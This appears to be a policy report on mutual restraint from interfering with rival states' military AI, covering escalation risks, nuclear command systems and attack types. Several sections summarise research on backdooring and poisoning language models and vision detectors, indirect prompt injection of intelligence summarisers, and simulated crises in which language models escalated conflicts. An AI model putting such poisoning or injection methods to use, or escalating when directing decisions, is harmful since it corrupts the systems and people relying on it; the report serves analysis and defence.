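# Should states promise not to attack each other's military AI? Mutual restraint and shared technical safeguards

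## The proposal and the background it needs

Armed forces now use AI systems to find targets, sort intelligence and advise commanders, which gives their rivals a reason to corrupt or disable those systems. One proposal for limiting the danger is that states promise not to do this where it could lead to a wider war, and that they work together on engineering measures to make the promise believable. The clearest early version is a 2023 policy brief, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, which Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "Decision advantage" is the hope that AI will help a commander understand a battle sooner than the enemy does, and act first.

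Most of Hoffman and Kim's recommendations concern how a military designs and uses its own AI systems. They say it should decide which properties a system needs for a given mission, limit AI to narrow questions, leave problems such as reading an adversary's intentions to people, and involve senior decision-makers in testing. Three other recommendations concern relations with other states. The United States should make clear which practices and safeguards it applies to AI systems that support decisions. It should work with other countries to develop technical safeguards and best practices to reduce the risk of catastrophic failures. It should also commit to restraint in offensive operations that use AI, and in operations that target AI systems, "where there are significant escalation risks".

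Escalation is the widening or intensifying of a conflict. Those last six words limit the promise to cases where interference could turn a small war into a large one, or a conventional war into a nuclear one, and in those cases both sides might plausibly prefer restraint. Without the qualifier, the promise would also cover a camouflage net that fools an image-recognition program, or the jamming of a drone in the middle of a battle. No army at war is likely to give up such tactics. Applying the qualifier is difficult because somebody has to judge the escalation risk before the operation, usually knowing little about what else the target system is connected to. One danger Hoffman and Kim describe is that interference may set off failures nobody foresaw, and an attacker cannot easily screen out that risk in advance. CSET's one-page *Summary of "Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for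 Military Decision Advantage"* leaves out the qualifier, which makes the commitment much broader than the brief's.

In their brief, Hoffman and Kim want the United States to act first and to encourage China to take similar precautions "to the extent possible". A mutual promise between rivals, backed by shared safeguards, goes a step further than their proposal.

CSET's summary groups the three requests together as ways of demonstrating assurances, which means giving other states grounds to believe that one's AI will not drag everybody into a war. A promise of restraint is not enough, because AI systems also fail when no enemy has touched them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes simulated crises in which language models directed eight nations. Most of the models did little to calm things down, even in scenarios that began neutrally,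 though no one was tampering with them. (The models are long superseded, and the researchers offered the result as a proof of concept.) If a system of this kind misbehaved during a real crisis, its owner would have to decide whether the rival had caused the trouble, and the rival's promise would be little comfort if the owner could not tell a fault from sabotage. A safeguard that detects tampering supplies some of the missing evidence, but safeguards alone leave each side free to keep looking for ways around them. And if a state has explained what checks it applies, its rival has at least some reason to read a strange action as a malfunction.

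### Machine learning in brief

Most of these systems use machine learning, which means that nobody writes the rules by which they reach their answers. Suppose an air force wants software that spots missile launchers in aerial photographs. Its engineers collect many thousands of photographs and label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". They then feed the photographs to a model, which is a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each photograph the model returns a guess, such as a 30 per cent chance of a launcher. A training program measures how far the guess is from the label and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds the guesses become good, and the engineers test the model on photographs that were not used in training. If the results satisfy them, they usually fix the numbers and install the model,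 which then gives a probability for each new photograph. Developers train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in much the same way at first, but to guess the next fragment of a text. They then train the models further to follow instructions.

The model has learned whatever pattern happened to separate the two piles of photographs. That may be the shape of a launcher, or it may be the forest clearings where launchers usually stood when they were photographed. The test will not reveal the difference if the test photographs share the same quirk. Such systems are prone to error in war because war keeps producing things that were not in the training data, some of them put there on purpose. Hoffman and Kim point out that some chance of unexpected behaviour always remains, and that the known methods for making a model more robust tend to reduce its performance or worsen some other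 weakness.

An adversary can attack this process through the labelled data, the training, the scene in front of the camera or the computers that run the finished model. An earlier CSET brief, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, warned that rivals might compromise suppliers or the training process to plant backdoors, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. This report uses "interference" to mean any act intended to make another state's AI system wrong, unavailable or subject to someone else's control.

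### What armed forces use it for

The systems that matter most for the proposal are more often decision-support systems than weapons. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions to a human commander, who decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes software that organises data into a common picture, produces suggestions suited to each user's job and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. The data can include sensor reports, satellite images, social media posts and feeds bought from companies. A rival can contribute to some of these inputs without breaking into any system.

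The best-documented case is the American military's Maven Smart System. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022 a team of 20 was using it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003, though other changes over those two decades probably account for some of the reduction. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a function) held licences.

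The American military then used Maven on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, where press reports describe the system as a key part of the rapid targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI tools can do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

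Evidence on other countries is thinner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, and cited the strikes on Iran as evidence (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

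Savings on this scale create dependence. If 20 people with a computer system replace 2,000, the other 1,980 are no longer there to take over when the system goes wrong. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that attackers can exploit an opponent's reliance on autonomy with poisoned data, deceptive inputs and electronic warfare. The group also doubts that human supervisors will catch the errors, since people under time pressure tend to approve what the machine suggests.

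Existing rules are a poor guide to which systems a promise should cover. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Negotiators who borrowed the directive's scope would therefore leave Maven out.

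### Nuclear command and control

The phrase "significant escalation risks" applies most clearly to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of a nuclear attack and order a response or withhold one. Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch, officers assess whether it is real, the leader confers with advisers, and any order goes to submarines, bomber bases and missile crews. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), distinguishes functions such as deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and directing the forces from NC3, the means of performing them. The United States is now modernising its NC3, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), scholars and policymakers have given this work less attention than the new missiles and submarines.

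NC3 and military AI only partly overlap. Much of an NC3 network may contain no machine learning, and a promise about AI would leave those parts unprotected unless it named them. An AI system well outside NC3 can also greatly affect nuclear stability. Shanahan's example is AI that reliably locates submerged missile submarines. The country that owns the submarines could lose confidence in its ability to strike back after an attack, and would have a strong motive to blind the system tracking them. The wording of the 2023 brief does not settle the hard question of whether a restraint commitment should protect such a system.

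### Confidence-building and arms control

Arms control usually means that states accept limits on the weapons they may build, hold or use, generally in a binding agreement with some way of checking compliance. One example was the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether the Cold War model can work for three nuclear peers.

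Confidence-building measures are less demanding than arms control. They are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies this distinction to the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026. Because neither measure limits what the two countries build, changes the balance between them, or includes verification or enforcement, Lonergan judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

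By that test, the first two requests in the 2023 brief, explaining one's safeguards and developing better ones with others, are confidence-building measures. The third, a promise not to interfere with certain systems, is harder to classify. It requires a state to give up a military option, which a hotline does not, but the state keeps all its weapons and AI systems. A state could make the promise in a treaty, or announce it and wait to see whether its rival follows. Whatever the promise is called, governments will want better evidence that the other side is keeping its word than they would want for a hotline, because the promise limits what they can do militarily.

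### Three different promises

Public discussion of AI and war tends to run together three promises that bind states in quite different ways.

A state can promise not to build or field a certain kind of military AI, such as AI in nuclear launch systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes a proposal of this broad kind, arguing for distinct new rules on AI-powered weapons. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have yet to renounce one formally.

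A state can also promise to keep humans in control of the AI it does field. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed that principle for nuclear weapons in November 2024. Two years later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions more generally, although, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out, no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

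The third promise is not to interfere with the other side's systems. This is the restraint commitment in the 2023 brief and the promise this report's title refers to. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) comes close to this promise by calling for clear norms on the legality and ethics of targeting AI infrastructure in war. According to the paper, how escalatory such an attack would be depends on how integral the AI is to the victim's military capabilities.

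The second and third promises are especially easy to confuse, because proposals for human control sometimes mention attacks on the other side. In September 2026, two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts published recommendations on AI and nuclear command. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a red line against AI that attacks such systems autonomously. Both ideas, as The Straits Times describes them, concern who or what may start an attack. A general could order one without breaking either rule, even though the attack would break a promise not to interfere.

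Conversely, two states could refrain from interfering with each other's systems and still let those systems fire without human approval. But human control does depend on non-interference in one respect. A commander who personally makes every decision on the advice of a system that an enemy has corrupted is only formally in control.

No government appears to have made the third promise publicly as of December 2026. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed principles on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Their commitments covered matters such as human responsibility, testing and training, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military* (2026), and concerned each country's own systems. Neither the United States nor China signed.

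## What counts as attacking a military AI system

Under the definition given earlier, an act counts as interference with a military AI system if the attacker intends to make the system produce errors, make it unavailable or put it under someone else's control. This covers failed attempts and backdoors that nobody ever triggers, but not mistakes the system makes on its own. The system includes the model and its data, sensors, networks and computers, so an attack on any of these can count as interference.

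The wording stays close to the standard American vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "deliberate interference" for two kinds of attack on systems that classify or predict. An availability attack stops users from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system fail at its task and give answers that suit the attacker. The taxonomy covers the leaking of secrets, such as details of the training data or the model, separately.

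NIST also leaves attacks on the underlying computer platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. That division makes sense for engineers but would work poorly in a promise between states, because a commander whose targeting system fails is no better off if the cause was wiped servers rather than corrupted training data.

Where an act of interference enters the system largely determines how quickly it works and how easily the victim can notice or undo it.

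| Where it acts | Typical acts | When the effect comes | Can the victim see it? | Can the victim undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning, backdoors | After training, perhaps years later | Rarely | Usually only by retraining |
| Inputs | Evasion, decoys, spoofed sensors, hidden instructions | At once | Sometimes, if a person checks the input | The model is unharmed, but decisions based on the error may be final |
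| The model | Altered weights | At once, or when a trigger appears | Only by checking against a clean copy | Yes, if a clean copy exists |
| Computers and links | Jamming, intrusion, physical destruction | At once, though an intruder may wait | Jamming and destruction yes, intrusion often not | Jamming stops with the jammer; destruction can be permanent |

### Training data

An attacker can poison a model by slipping photographs of tanks labelled "truck" into its training data, so that it learns the mistake. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning, in which only pictures containing some trigger, such as a coloured square, carry the false label. The finished model works normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this kind of backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first on the training data and later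 to put the trigger in front of the finished model.

Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. This made large models seem safer, since even 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until they encountered the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

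The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The team measured success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably worse writing, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

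A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is about the simplest kind, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it persists through the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related test, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They poisoned only the initial web text, then used clean data to turn their models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived. In their largest model, which is still small by current standards, it worked on about 92 per cent of test prompts when they allowed 32 attempts at each. Poisoned and clean models scored within a point of each other on standard benchmarks after the initial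 training, so capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. But this attack used far more poison, one part in a thousand of the training text. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a less effective kind of trigger, success fell to 1.4 per cent. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't hold for every backdoor, and one that does something militarily useful may well need more poisoned documents.

Image recognition, which matters more for targeting, looks harder to poison. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled the vehicles in them as trucks. With 20 per cent of the pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. With 40 per cent poisoned, it succeeded up to 52 per cent of the time,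 but the detector's accuracy score on clean pictures fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop its owner would probably notice. The detectors also mistook many unpatched vehicles for trucks, so some of the attack's apparent success may have come from the false labels rather than the patch.

The two results are closer when counted in examples rather than shares, because 40 per cent of that collection is fewer than 600 pictures. Poisoned examples are harder to hide in a small dataset. Armed forces may not keep that advantage. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers are starting to use the big open datasets and ready-trained models common in civilian work. Building everything themselves is slow and sometimes impossible.

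### Inputs

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model itself. The attacker alters a scene or signal slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model produces a different answer. Vassilev and colleagues list known cases, including stop signs that software classified as speed limit signs and self-driving cars that swerved into oncoming lanes. The effect is immediate and ends when the model no longer receives the altered input, but a missile fired in the meantime cannot be recalled.

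It is less clear how much of this would work in a war. Many published attacks calculate which tiny changes to a picture would most affect the model's answer, which requires access to the model or a good substitute. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that such methods may not be realistic against working systems. Vassilev and colleagues consider the most practical attacks to be those that require no inside knowledge, only the ability to query the system and see its answers. But an enemy is unlikely to be able to query an army's targeting software. Cruder methods, such as deploying decoys, dazzling cameras and sending false radio or satellite signals, do not need that access.

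A language model that summarises intelligence reports is vulnerable in another way, because it receives its user's instructions and the reports as one stream of text, and nothing in its design firmly separates the two. A sentence planted in a web page or a captured document can therefore work as an instruction, for instance to leave a certain unit out of the summary. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection, and the NIST taxonomy lists it as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy. A careful reader of the source document might spot the planted sentence, but people use summarisers to avoid reading the sources in full.

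### The model, its computers and its links

A trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are stored in a file. A spy at the supplier, or the supplier itself, can alter some of them so that the model behaves differently, either immediately or only when a trigger appears. An inspector cannot spot the change by looking at billions of numbers, but an owner who has kept a clean copy can simply compare the two files and restore the clean one. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with because the corruption is present in every copy from the start.

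A military AI model depends on chips, power supplies, cooling systems, cables and satellites, and older military methods can reach all of them. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares the ways to attack them. Electronic warfare can jam or spoof signals reversibly and without killing anyone, but it has limited range and requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. Cyber operations need good intelligence beforehand about which datasets and processing centres matter, and the victim may find it hard to assess the damage or identify the attacker while events are still unfolding. A missile strike leaves no doubt that an attack has happened. The report also considers nuclear weapons designed to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse, which can affect electronics for seconds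 or permanently. Experts at the project's workshop considered the use of these weapons over NATO territory unacceptable.

### Espionage, camouflage, jamming and hacking

Armies spied, hid and jammed long before they had AI, so a definition of attack that included all of this would be useless. Espionage is the easiest to exclude, since a spy who copies information leaves the system working as before.

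Camouflage, electronic warfare and cyberattack are harder to classify, because each can be used to interfere with an AI system. A useful test is whether the act would have had any point if the AI had not been there. A net that hides a truck from pilots would have been useful in 1944, so it remains ordinary camouflage even if it also defeats an image classifier. Shutting down a headquarters' email is an ordinary cyberattack, but using the same break-in to shut down the servers that run a targeting model is interference.

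Whether an act counts as interference depends on the attacker's motive, which victims mostly have to infer from the act's effects. An attacker may have several motives, and the act counts as interference if one of them was to disable or mislead the AI.

### Hard cases

Paint on a tank can be either camouflage or interference with an AI system. A pattern that hides the tank from both a gunner and a computer is camouflage. If the gunner plainly sees a tank but the classifier returns "truck", the paint is interference, because it would have been pointless without the AI. Liezenga and colleagues consider a variant in which an army fixes a printed patch to its tanks to trigger a backdoor. The patch completes an act that began when someone tampered with the enemy's training data, perhaps years before.

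Jamming a drone's radio link is ordinary electronic warfare when a human pilot is steering by that link, because no AI is involved. If the drone flies itself and the jamming only stops it sending video home, its own AI still works, but a decision-support system at headquarters loses one of its inputs. The jamming is interference if that system was the target. When a group of drones coordinates by radio, jamming stops their AI from functioning as designed, and Kunertova notes that jamming autonomous drones works only when they communicate in this way. A soldier operating a jammer at the front will often not know which kind of drone is overhead, so a rule that depended on the difference would be impossible to follow in the middle of a battle.

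Copying a model's weights without changing them is espionage, and NIST classifies it under privacy. It is still an awkward case, because the thief gains a copy of the model on which to calculate and rehearse, which the more sophisticated evasion attacks require. Kunertova's experts put spying on suppliers' laboratories among the most likely hostile acts against military AI. An owner who discovers the break-in cannot tell at first whether the intruder only read the file or also altered it, and may have to take the system out of service to find out, so copying can temporarily have the same effect as an attack even though it falls outside the definition.

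Poisoning a public dataset raises the problem of intent. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments left on websites would end up in the training data of language models. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has a comment section (3.4 per cent), that the comment survives text extraction (71.9 per cent), and that the page then passes the developers' filters (5.5 per cent). The result is about 0.13 per cent of pages, nearly twice Wikipedia's share of one modern training set. They estimate that an attacker would have to try to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents, which they consider feasible with automation.

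Getting text into a model's training data does not guarantee much influence. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, later training on clean instructions removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters retained about 40 per cent of it, and one with 709 million retained under 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models. Later training may remove a diffuse bias more easily than a fixed response to a trigger, but nobody has yet compared the two in models as large as the best current ones.

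Suppose a rival's army trains on the poisoned dataset. A company that poisoned it to smear a competitor has not interfered with a military AI system, even though the army's model may have picked up the bias. An intelligence service that planted the same sentences in the hope that the army would use them has interfered with one, although the effect on the army's model is the same. The poisoner also cannot confine the damage to the army, because the poison reaches everyone who trains on the dataset, possibly including developers in the poisoner's own country.

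Iranian drones have already struck data centres said to support military AI. On 1 March 2026 they hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first publicly confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the centres supported American military and intelligence networks. State media added that the American military was using AI models hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The outages disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service. In September Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates, although most customers had moved by then, according to *Iranian strikes on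 AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Help Net Security, 2026).

It is uncertain whether the strikes affected any military AI. According to The Intercept (2026), it was unclear whether the buildings served military purposes or whether the attacks had hampered anyone's use of AI in the war. Researchers quoted by Georgia Tech said that American rules keep military data in the United States or on military bases unless someone grants special permission, and that they knew of no such permission for the Gulf. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* mentions other reasons for Iran to strike, namely to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up scarce air defences.

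Iran said that disabling military AI was one aim of the strikes, so they count as interference, or at least as attempted interference. Whether they were lawful is a separate question, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that the answer depends largely on how much a given centre contributes to military action. Iran could not easily have known what was running in those buildings, which is a problem for anyone drafting a promise. This uncertainty will recur because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, also sell cloud services to the public.

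### Does AI add a new kind of vulnerability?

Kunertova's report concludes that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once an alliance needs such systems to see, decide and act. If that is right, much of this sorting is unnecessary. The conclusion is an informed judgement based on desk research, interviews and a closed workshop, not a test result.

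The judgement seems right for sensors, computers and links. Kunertova's experts named four likely actions against military AI: blinding reconnaissance sensors, damaging undersea cables, spying on suppliers, and spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms. The first three would have been familiar to Cold War staff officers. The experts also rated people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, since people fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. The doubts in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* about mathematically refined attacks also support the judgement.

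The claim does not hold for training data. A conventional hacker exploits a flaw in a program or tricks somebody who has a password, and once the defenders find the flaw they can usually repair it. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, nobody broke into anything. The training program worked as its designers intended, and its code contained no error to fix. Vassilev and colleagues hold that the statistical nature of machine learning opens routes of attack beyond those that threaten traditional software. They add that widely used learning algorithms have no proofs of security comparable to those in cryptography, so engineers adopt defences because they have seemed to work so far.

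A defender of Kunertova's view could reply that feeding the enemy false information is as old as war, and that poisoning a dataset is only a modern version of forging a dispatch. The purpose is the same, but a staff that doubts a dispatch can discard it, whereas the owner of a poisoned model cannot find the offending documents by inspecting the model and may have no reason to look for them. This difference matters in practice for a promise between states, because a pledge not to break into military networks would not bind someone who poisons data without entering one.

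Kunertova is more convincing about consequences. Kunertova warns that as these systems become more complex, it becomes harder to tell foreign interference from a breakdown that nobody caused.

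## The argument that interference makes war more likely

A government that cannot tell sabotage from a breakdown may respond to the wrong one, and the case for restraint starts from that danger. It has four premises:

1. In a crisis, leaders will rely on AI systems, directly or through staff who use them.
2. Interference with those systems has effects that the attacker cannot fully predict.
3. A victim who discovers interference cannot quickly tell how far the corruption goes.
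4. Leaders who are unsure whether their vital systems still work feel pressure to act early, while they still can.

If all four claims hold, an operation meant to gain a small advantage can start or widen a war that neither side wanted. Some of the claims are better supported than others. The argument depends most on the claim about acting early, and the largest relevant experiment provides some evidence against it.

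### Three ways a conflict can widen

CSET's 2023 brief describes three ways a failing AI system could lead to a wider conflict: accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. The scenarios that follow are invented.

Accidental escalation happens when an action has an effect that nobody intended. Suppose that during a standoff at sea, country A alters the software country B uses to sort radar tracks, so that B will overlook A's reconnaissance drones. A does not know that the same software guides the automatic defences on B's ships. The altered software misclassifies one of A's patrol aircraft as a missile, and one of B's ships shoots the aircraft down. Both governments now have to respond to deaths that neither intended.

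In inadvertent escalation, people act deliberately but someone misjudges what the act means. Suppose B tries to deter an attack by planting false reports of reinforcements where A's decision-support system will collect them. The system counts the reinforcements, as B hoped, but classifies them as preparation for an offensive. A's commander moves missile units forward as a precaution, and B concludes that A is about to strike. CSET attributes this pathway to AI systems that are insecure, badly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem, so it can occur without enemy interference. A's system could have misread genuine reinforcements in the same way.

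Interference can lead a state to escalate deliberately. Suppose A and B are close to war when A's engineers find unfamiliar code in the software that combines A's missile-warning data. They don't know what it does, or whether the intruder has also reached the links to A's submarines. B may have put it there years ago just to copy files. Advisers tell A's president that the country can retaliate today but might not be able to tomorrow, and the president orders a strike on B's missile bases. CSET limits this pathway to moments when conflict already appears imminent, which seems right. In peacetime, the same discovery would more likely lead to an investigation and a diplomatic protest.

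Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, applies the same three terms to the ways a nuclear war might begin. Deliberate escalation is most likely when an attack threatens a state's control of its nuclear forces, and inadvertent escalation is most likely when an attack makes it harder for the state to tell what is happening. Accidents become more likely when the fear of attack has already led a state to put its weapons on alert or hand launch authority to lower commanders.

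### Nuclear and conventional forces on one network

The shooting at sea happened because one piece of software did two jobs. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share equipment in the same way. Specialists call this entanglement. According to Schneider, missile warning depended for most of the nuclear age on a few satellites that rarely did anything else. Digital sensors now collect data for both nuclear and conventional missions, and the same centres process all of it.

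American policy is to integrate nuclear command systems further with those of the rest of the military. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services, using AI to organise and analyse the data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

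James Acton, a nuclear specialist whom Schneider quotes, argues that each side in a conventional war would have strong reasons to attack the systems that direct the other's conventional forces. If those systems also serve nuclear forces, he argues, the attacks may unintentionally cripple nuclear command, and the victim could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. Russian doctrine treats any attack on Russia's NC3 as a possible justification for nuclear use, according to *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023).

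Entanglement also has a benefit, because a large and varied collection of sensors is hard to blind, and software that compares their readings can discard those that do not match the rest. Schneider therefore argues that the danger depends on the network's structure. She expects inadvertent nuclear use to be most likely where nuclear and conventional data pass through a few large hubs.

Separating the two networks would solve this problem but create another if the nuclear network still depended on a few hubs. An attacker would then know exactly what a successful attack on a hub would achieve, and Schneider thinks this design creates the greatest temptation to start a nuclear war deliberately. A separate network with many small nodes avoids both problems but is the least efficient and most expensive design. These are hypotheses, which Schneider derives from network theory and public descriptions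 of nuclear forces.

### What tampering does to a warning

Schneider considers attacks that undermine trust in data more dangerous than attacks that disable equipment. Some arithmetic with invented numbers helps to explain why.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack at a given moment in a crisis is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000 when there is no attack. Over a million such moments, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. The other 999,000 moments would produce about 100 false alarms. So about 990 of every 1,090 alarms would be real, and a leader who hears one should put the chance of an attack at about 91 per cent.

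Suppose somebody tampers with the system and raises the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100. The same million moments now produce 9,990 false alarms alongside the 990 real ones, so an alarm means only about a 9 per cent chance of attack. Tampering that instead cuts detection to 50 per cent mainly makes the system's silence less reliable. The system then misses 500 attacks in 1,000 rather than 10, so the chance that an attack is under way when no alarm sounds is about 50 times higher.

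| Condition of the warning system | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Working as designed | 91% | 1 in 100,000 |
| False alarms raised to 1 in 100 | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Detection cut to 50% | 83% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |

Leaders would not know which row described their system. If they thought there was one chance in ten that somebody had raised the false-alarm rate, an alarm would mean a 48 per cent chance of attack, which is so close to even odds that they could not tell whether the attack was real.

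Discovering the tampering would also make them more suspicious of the rival, since a state that corrupts a warning system may be planning to attack. If that suspicion raised their starting estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an alarm from the system with too many false alarms would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. Silence from the system that misses half of attacks would leave a chance of 1 in 200.

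None of this shows that tampering leads to war. A state that can't trust an alarm has a reason to wait, which could prevent a war over a false alarm or leave a real attack unanswered. The pressure to act early comes more from being unable to assume that no alarm means no attack, and even then a 1 in 200 chance of an attack is a poor reason to start a nuclear war.

The example also has only one warning system, whereas a careful state would want several. Suppose the state also had a radar that had not been interfered with, kept the original error rates and shared no faults with the first system. If the radar confirmed the first system's alarm, the chance of attack would rise from 9 per cent to above 99 per cent, and if it detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,000. A second source undoes most of the harm done by the interference, provided the two do not pass through the same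 corrupted hub.

### Whether leaders will rely on AI

Government statements seem to contradict the premise about reliance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives practical reasons to expect that humans will keep control. A machine making these decisions would have to withstand an enemy's manipulation of its inputs, which has proved very hard to achieve, and there are no data from nuclear wars to train it on.

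But the argument applies even if machines make no decisions, as long as staff get their information from software like Maven. When the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to think through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, it considered an AI adviser unlikely to replace members of the National Security Council but capable of changing how they reach decisions. Military spending on AI is also rising. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) cites an estimate that it doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

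Leaders might ignore an AI adviser, and there is some evidence that they would. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, ran a tabletop exercise as part of a project sponsored by the US State Department. Players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. In successive rounds, the organisers put AI into parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), merged its data streams, added decision support, and had an adversary attack the decision support. Wehsener and colleagues report that the players had more confidence in human sources than in machines, but did not measure how much more.

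Even so, the players were willing to leave the systems on during the crisis, partly to find out how well they worked. Some would test a system then but not act on its output. A staff under pressure is unlikely to keep testing a system for long without acting on what it produces.

A larger war game suggests that people do not adjust their trust in AI very precisely to what they are told about it. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Some teams were told that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. The organisers also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference had a statistically detectable effect on what the teams recommended. If experts do not respond to a plain statement about accuracy, they may not respond sensibly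 to a vague report that someone could have tampered with the system.

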